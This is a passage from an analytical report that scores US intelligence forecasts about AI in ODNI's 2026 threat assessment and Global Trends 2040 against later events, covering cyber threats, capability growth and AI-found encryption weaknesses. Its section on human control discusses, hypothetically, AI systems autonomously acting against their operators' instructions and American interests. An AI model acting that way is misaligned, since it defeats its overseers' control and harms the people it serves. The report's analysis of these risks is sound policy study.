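| China is the most capable competitor in AI | Stated directly | "The IC assesses" | "The IC assesses" |
| China aims to displace the US as AI leader by 2030 | Stated directly | Absent | "The IC assesses" |
| "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S." | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Adopting AI at scale poses risks | "risks" | "serious risks" | "serious risks" |
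| AI will "likely accelerate" cyber threats | Present | Present | Present |
| Humans must remain in control of AI | Stated directly | Stated directly | Stated directly |

The written text of ODNI (2026) uses the phrase "the IC assesses" three times, where "IC" means the intelligence community. Gabbard used it more than thirty times in the Senate, after telling viewers that she was not giving her "personal views or opinions". The phrase shows whose judgment a claim is, but not how likely the claim is to be true.

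The 2030 aim is probably missing from the Senate version because of a cut for time or a slip in reading, not because the agencies had withdrawn the claim or Gabbard wanted to avoid it. ODNI published the full assessment, with the aim in it, on the day of the Senate hearing, and Gabbard included the aim in the House version a day later.

The sentence about China overtaking the United States may be missing a "not". ODNI wrote that "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S., AI adoption at scale" poses risks. "Even if" normally introduces something that might be expected to remove the problem, and a Chinese victory is unlikely to reassure an American committee. The sentence would read more naturally with "does not", meaning that the widespread use of AI is risky even if China fails to pull ahead. But ODNI may have meant what it wrote, that these risks exist whichever country is ahead.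 Gabbard left the sentence out in both chambers, so the spoken versions don't show which meaning was intended. On either reading, the sentence is hypothetical and gives no estimate of how likely China is to overtake the United States.

The testimony also forecasts that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, as both attackers and defenders use it to work faster and more effectively. This forecast appears in all three texts of the testimony but not in the full 2026 assessment, whose cyber pages do not mention AI. The testimony gives the example of an extortion operation in August 2025, in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described the operation as "China-run" and attributed this to Gabbard, but she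 did not say so in either chamber, and the written text names no country.

### The sentence on human control

In the 2026 edition, ODNI treats the autonomy of AI systems as a danger in itself, which it did not do in the previous two editions. It writes that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. It adds that military and intelligence applications carry risks that require "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before they are deployed broadly.

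In the written testimony, ODNI goes further and says it is critical that humans remain in control of how AI is used and of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Gabbard repeated this almost unchanged in both chambers.

That sentence combines two worries. Control over "how AI is used" concerns what people do with it, such as a commander letting software choose targets or a criminal using it to break into a hospital's network. Control over the machines concerns systems that act against human interests on their own. Laws and orders can restrain a commander, but not a system that has stopped following instructions. ODNI doesn't say which worry is greater, or whether it means today's systems or future ones.

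The main statement, "It will be critical to ensure," is advice to Congress, not a prediction. The only claim about the world is that the machines "may threaten" American interests, with no probability given. Gabbard introduced many of her other statements to the Senate with "the IC assesses" but, perhaps deliberately, did not use the phrase here.

ODNI advises getting the risks of autonomy under control before broad deployment, but in the same paragraph it reports that armed forces have already used AI to influence targeting. It does not say whether that use counts as broad deployment, or whether anyone had reduced the risks first.

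The analysts could have given a graded judgment. For example, they could have written that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm during the next year by acting against its operators' instructions, and then separately described how good their evidence was. They did say that AI will "likely" accelerate cyber threats, and ODNI projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. A member of Congress dividing money between missile defence and the control of AI therefore has a number for the missile threat but only an exhortation about AI.

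## How have outside readers judged the AI claims, and how do they compare with events?

In 2021, reviewers of *Global Trends 2040* paid little attention to AI. By 2026, commentators on the Annual Threat Assessment were treating AI as one of its main subjects, and their biggest complaint was that ODNI had left something out.

### Global Trends 2040 in 2021

The National Intelligence Council released *Global Trends 2040* on 8 April 2021. In *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures*, a reviewer for World Politics Review stressed the end of American dominance. He thought the council was on "firmest ground" with its four main trends, including technology, but the first figures he gave were about population. Population forecasts are firm because nearly everyone who will be an adult in 2040 had been born by 2021. AI forecasts have no comparable basis, so the reviewer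 was probably too generous to the technology chapter.

Bloomberg's *U.S. Spy Agencies Warn of Threats From Digital Currency to AI* (2021) mentioned AI in its headline and opening sentence, but only two of the eight trends it listed involved AI, one about better weapons and the other about propaganda. The reporters repeated the council's claims without testing them. *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust* (2021), published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, was mostly about the pandemic, population, climate and public distrust. It mentioned AI only in an embedded post from the association's own magazine.

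Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists came closest to a real critique. In the optimistic scenario, democracies lead the world in AI by the mid-2030s and top scientists flee China and Russia for the West. Aftergood cited research showing that US immigration rules made it hard for foreign AI students and professionals to stay. He also doubted that free societies always lead in technology, pointing to the range of robots that Russia's armed forces were developing despite political repression.

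Evidence so far supports the second doubt. In 2026 ODNI said China had a large pool of AI talent and was spreading the technology at scale, which is hard to reconcile with its best people having left. But ODNI also put the United States ahead in AI innovation, and the scenario covers another decade.

Aftergood, Bloomberg and ASIS did not mention artificial general intelligence or "runaway AI", which is understandable because the council gave those subjects only a few lines.

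### Reactions to the threat assessments

Taylor (2024) wrote in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, an article in the American Institute of Physics' policy newsletter, that AI and biotechnology were a major focus of that year's ATA. He reported a concern that the two could widen access to weapons of mass destruction. The assessment's technology section mentions new chemical weapons but doesn't discuss who might obtain them.

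Commentators on the 2026 edition agreed that AI had become more prominent. Defense One wrote that AI now runs through ODNI's account of every adversary. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI)* (2026) described AI, autonomy and space systems as moving since 2024 from supporting capabilities to "central drivers of power and risk". For AI, the change was less steady, because it lost its place in a general technology section in 2025 and regained one in 2026.

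Montgomery and Yang (2026) are analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China and Iran. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, they praised ODNI's technology chapter for presenting AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for adversaries and for linking them to the defence of critical infrastructure. The praise is generous, because the chapter comes closest to that link when it discusses the encryption that protects financial and health records, and ODNI's cyber pages discuss infrastructure at length without mentioning AI. Montgomery and Yang were less happy with the cyber pages, where they thought ODNI hedged on specific operations already under way.

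Carlotta Kozlowskyj, writing for the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute in London, named two of those operations, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, which were Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure that ODNI did not name. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, also argued that the administration was cutting federal research budgets while its intelligence agencies described technological leadership as vital. Her budget criticism may be fair, but she overstates the assessment in writing that it "called for" more domestic chip production. ODNI wrote only that making chips at home is a priority for the United States, China and other countries.

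Most of this commentary comes from defence journalists and security analysts. Defense One, Small Wars Journal and Kozlowskyj discuss how much importance ODNI gave AI, but don't test its claims about what AI systems can do or compare Chinese models with American ones.

### The missing subject: disinformation and elections

The main criticism of the 2026 assessment is that ODNI wrote almost nothing about AI in disinformation, election interference or repression. Defense One made this criticism most fully, and Kozlowskyj listed disinformation and elections among the report's significant omissions.

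In sharp contrast, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) warned of deepfakes and said that people in war zones and unstable countries might be among the most valuable targets for Russian deepfakes. It also said states were becoming more skilled at digital campaigns to sway voters.

Officials went further at the 2024 hearing, according to Defense One. Brett Holmgren, then head of intelligence at the State Department, said generative AI would make it easier for groups with few resources to interfere in elections. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that after the war in Gaza began, extremists in the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire lone attackers. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns in Ukraine.

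The critics are right about the 2026 text. ODNI lists disinformation among Russia's tools, along with cyber attacks and the manipulation of energy markets, but doesn't connect it with AI. In the AI section, it says generative models can produce "realistic video and audio", but only to explain why the world is so interested in them.

The assessment also omitted foreign threats to US elections, for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked Gabbard whether she was saying there was no foreign threat to the 2026 midterms. She replied that the intelligence community "has been and continues to remain focused" on any intelligence showing a potential threat, without saying what the agencies had found or why the subject was missing.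 Warner also complained that the agencies had not responded to the committee's requests for briefings on foreign interference.

Neither the assessment nor Gabbard's opening statement explains the omission. Gabbard said only in general terms that the assessment follows "the structure of priorities" in the President's National Security Strategy. If those priorities also determined which subjects were included, disinformation could have been left out because the White House ranked it low, even if the analysts were as worried as before. The omission could also be defended on the grounds that the ATA covers only the most direct and serious threats. That would be a good reason if the agencies had concluded that AI-made disinformation was less dangerous than in 2024, but they haven't published such a conclusion.

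Defense One put the omission in a political context, reporting that over the previous two years the Republican Party and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, forced universities to end monitoring programmes and closed a State Department office that worked on the problem. Allied governments were still worried, and the day before ODNI released the assessment, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". The political explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that an official told the analysts to drop the subject.

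Warner was already suspicious of omissions. At the same hearing, he accused Gabbard of skipping parts of her written statement on Iran that contradicted the President. She answered that time was running long.

### Two errors in the commentary

Kozlowskyj was wrong to write that the 2026 assessment had a section on technological challenges "for the first time", because the 2024 edition had a "Disruptive Technology" section.

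The other error is Defense One's description of the AI-aided extortion of August 2025 as "China-run". In both the CNN (2026) and ODNI transcripts, Gabbard blames unnamed "cyber actors". She gave the example shortly after describing ransomware gangs and other non-state groups, so the context suggests criminals, if anyone. The error makes a case of AI-aided crime look like evidence about China.

### Claims that nobody can score yet

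Most of the AI statements in the two series can't be checked against events because they are too vague, express only a possibility, or are about dates still years away.

| Statement | Year | Obstacle to scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving into its "industrial age" | 2024 | The phrase has no agreed meaning |
| Breakthroughs in AI and biotechnology "could lead to" new threats, such as advanced drones | 2024 | Possibility wording |
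| AI's impact on all industries "will increase" | 2026 | No measure, and almost any growth would count |
| Machines "may threaten" American interests autonomously | 2026 | Possibility wording |
| China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 | 2026 | Describes an aim, and the date is four years off |
| New technologies are "likely" to create more jobs than they destroy | 2021 | The period ends in 2040 |
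| AI "will confer strong advantages" on armed forces that adopt it | 2021 | ODNI reports that armies have used AI, but not how much it helped them |

Four other claims are specific enough to compare with the record up to December 2026.

### Repression abroad

One trend ODNI forecast in 2024 for the next several years was the use of generative AI against critics abroad. Defense One wrote in 2026 that this was "well underway", citing the spread of AI-made disinformation on social media, often with support from China, Russia and other authoritarian governments.

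Defense One's examples don't settle whether the forecast is right, because they support a different claim. A fake video meant to turn American voters against their government is propaganda, while repression abroad means targeting particular people, for instance by threatening an exile or tracking a journalist. The forecast may well be correct, and its time frame runs to about the end of the decade.

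### Faster cyber attacks

Gabbard's forecast that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats has done better. In June 2026, three months after she made it, the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance jointly warned of AI-powered attacks, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies were especially worried about hospitals and water treatment plants.

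Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached much the same view. It wrote in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI was already beginning to reshape the threat and was "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, though unlikely to change what attackers want. By December it had issued a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

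All this supports the direction of the forecast, but most of it is warnings about what attackers can do or soon will. A proper test would compare the number and speed of real attacks before and after March 2026. Some of the warnings aren't independent, since US agencies belong to the Five Eyes and several of the companies sell security products. The forecast was also fairly safe, because the extortion case Gabbard used to illustrate it was already seven months old.

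### The pace of progress

Gabbard also told the Senate that AI capabilities "are rapidly advancing". She gave no figure, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since published one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set. METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

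At that rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and grows about tenfold in a year. Gabbard was therefore right, but "rapidly" would also have been a fair description of much slower progress. A yearly report on AI can also go out of date quickly, since at that rate the horizon doubles more than twice in the eight months that separated her testimony from METR's update.

Global Trends 2040 compares less well with events. The National Intelligence Council expected the benefits of AI by 2040 to include improved software for everyday tasks. Less than six years after the study came out, AI systems could, by METR's measure, complete some programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than three working days. The council's forecast wasn't wrong, but it gave readers little idea of how far AI might advance so soon. METR's measure requires success only half the time, so it doesn't show that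 the systems are reliable, and results on software tasks may not carry over to other kinds of work.

### Encryption

In March 2026 ODNI attributed the threat to encryption to quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful one could break the encryption that now protects financial, medical and government data. ODNI wrote that no country had built such a machine and that it was unclear how long that would take. It did not mention codebreaking in the AI section, a page earlier.

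Signs that AI might matter here came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model to find better attacks on two algorithms. These were HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

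The next discoveries did concern systems in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. It urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies now plan to move their systems to the newer methods by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

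The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

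ODNI discussed AI and quantum computing side by side without warning that AI could help people find flaws in encryption. Less than nine months later, the NSA was telling network operators to hurry because of such flaws. A powerful enough quantum computer would still threaten today's encryption, as ODNI wrote, and ODNI never said that this was the only danger. The two dangers may be connected, because Whitehouse declined to say whether exploiting the new flaws would take a quantum computer.

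Quantum-resistant encryption, in which ODNI had noted growing interest, is the recommended defence against both quantum computers and the weaknesses found in 2026. An organisation that adopted it because of quantum computers would also have protected itself against those weaknesses. According to Martin, Whitehouse said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had this protection.
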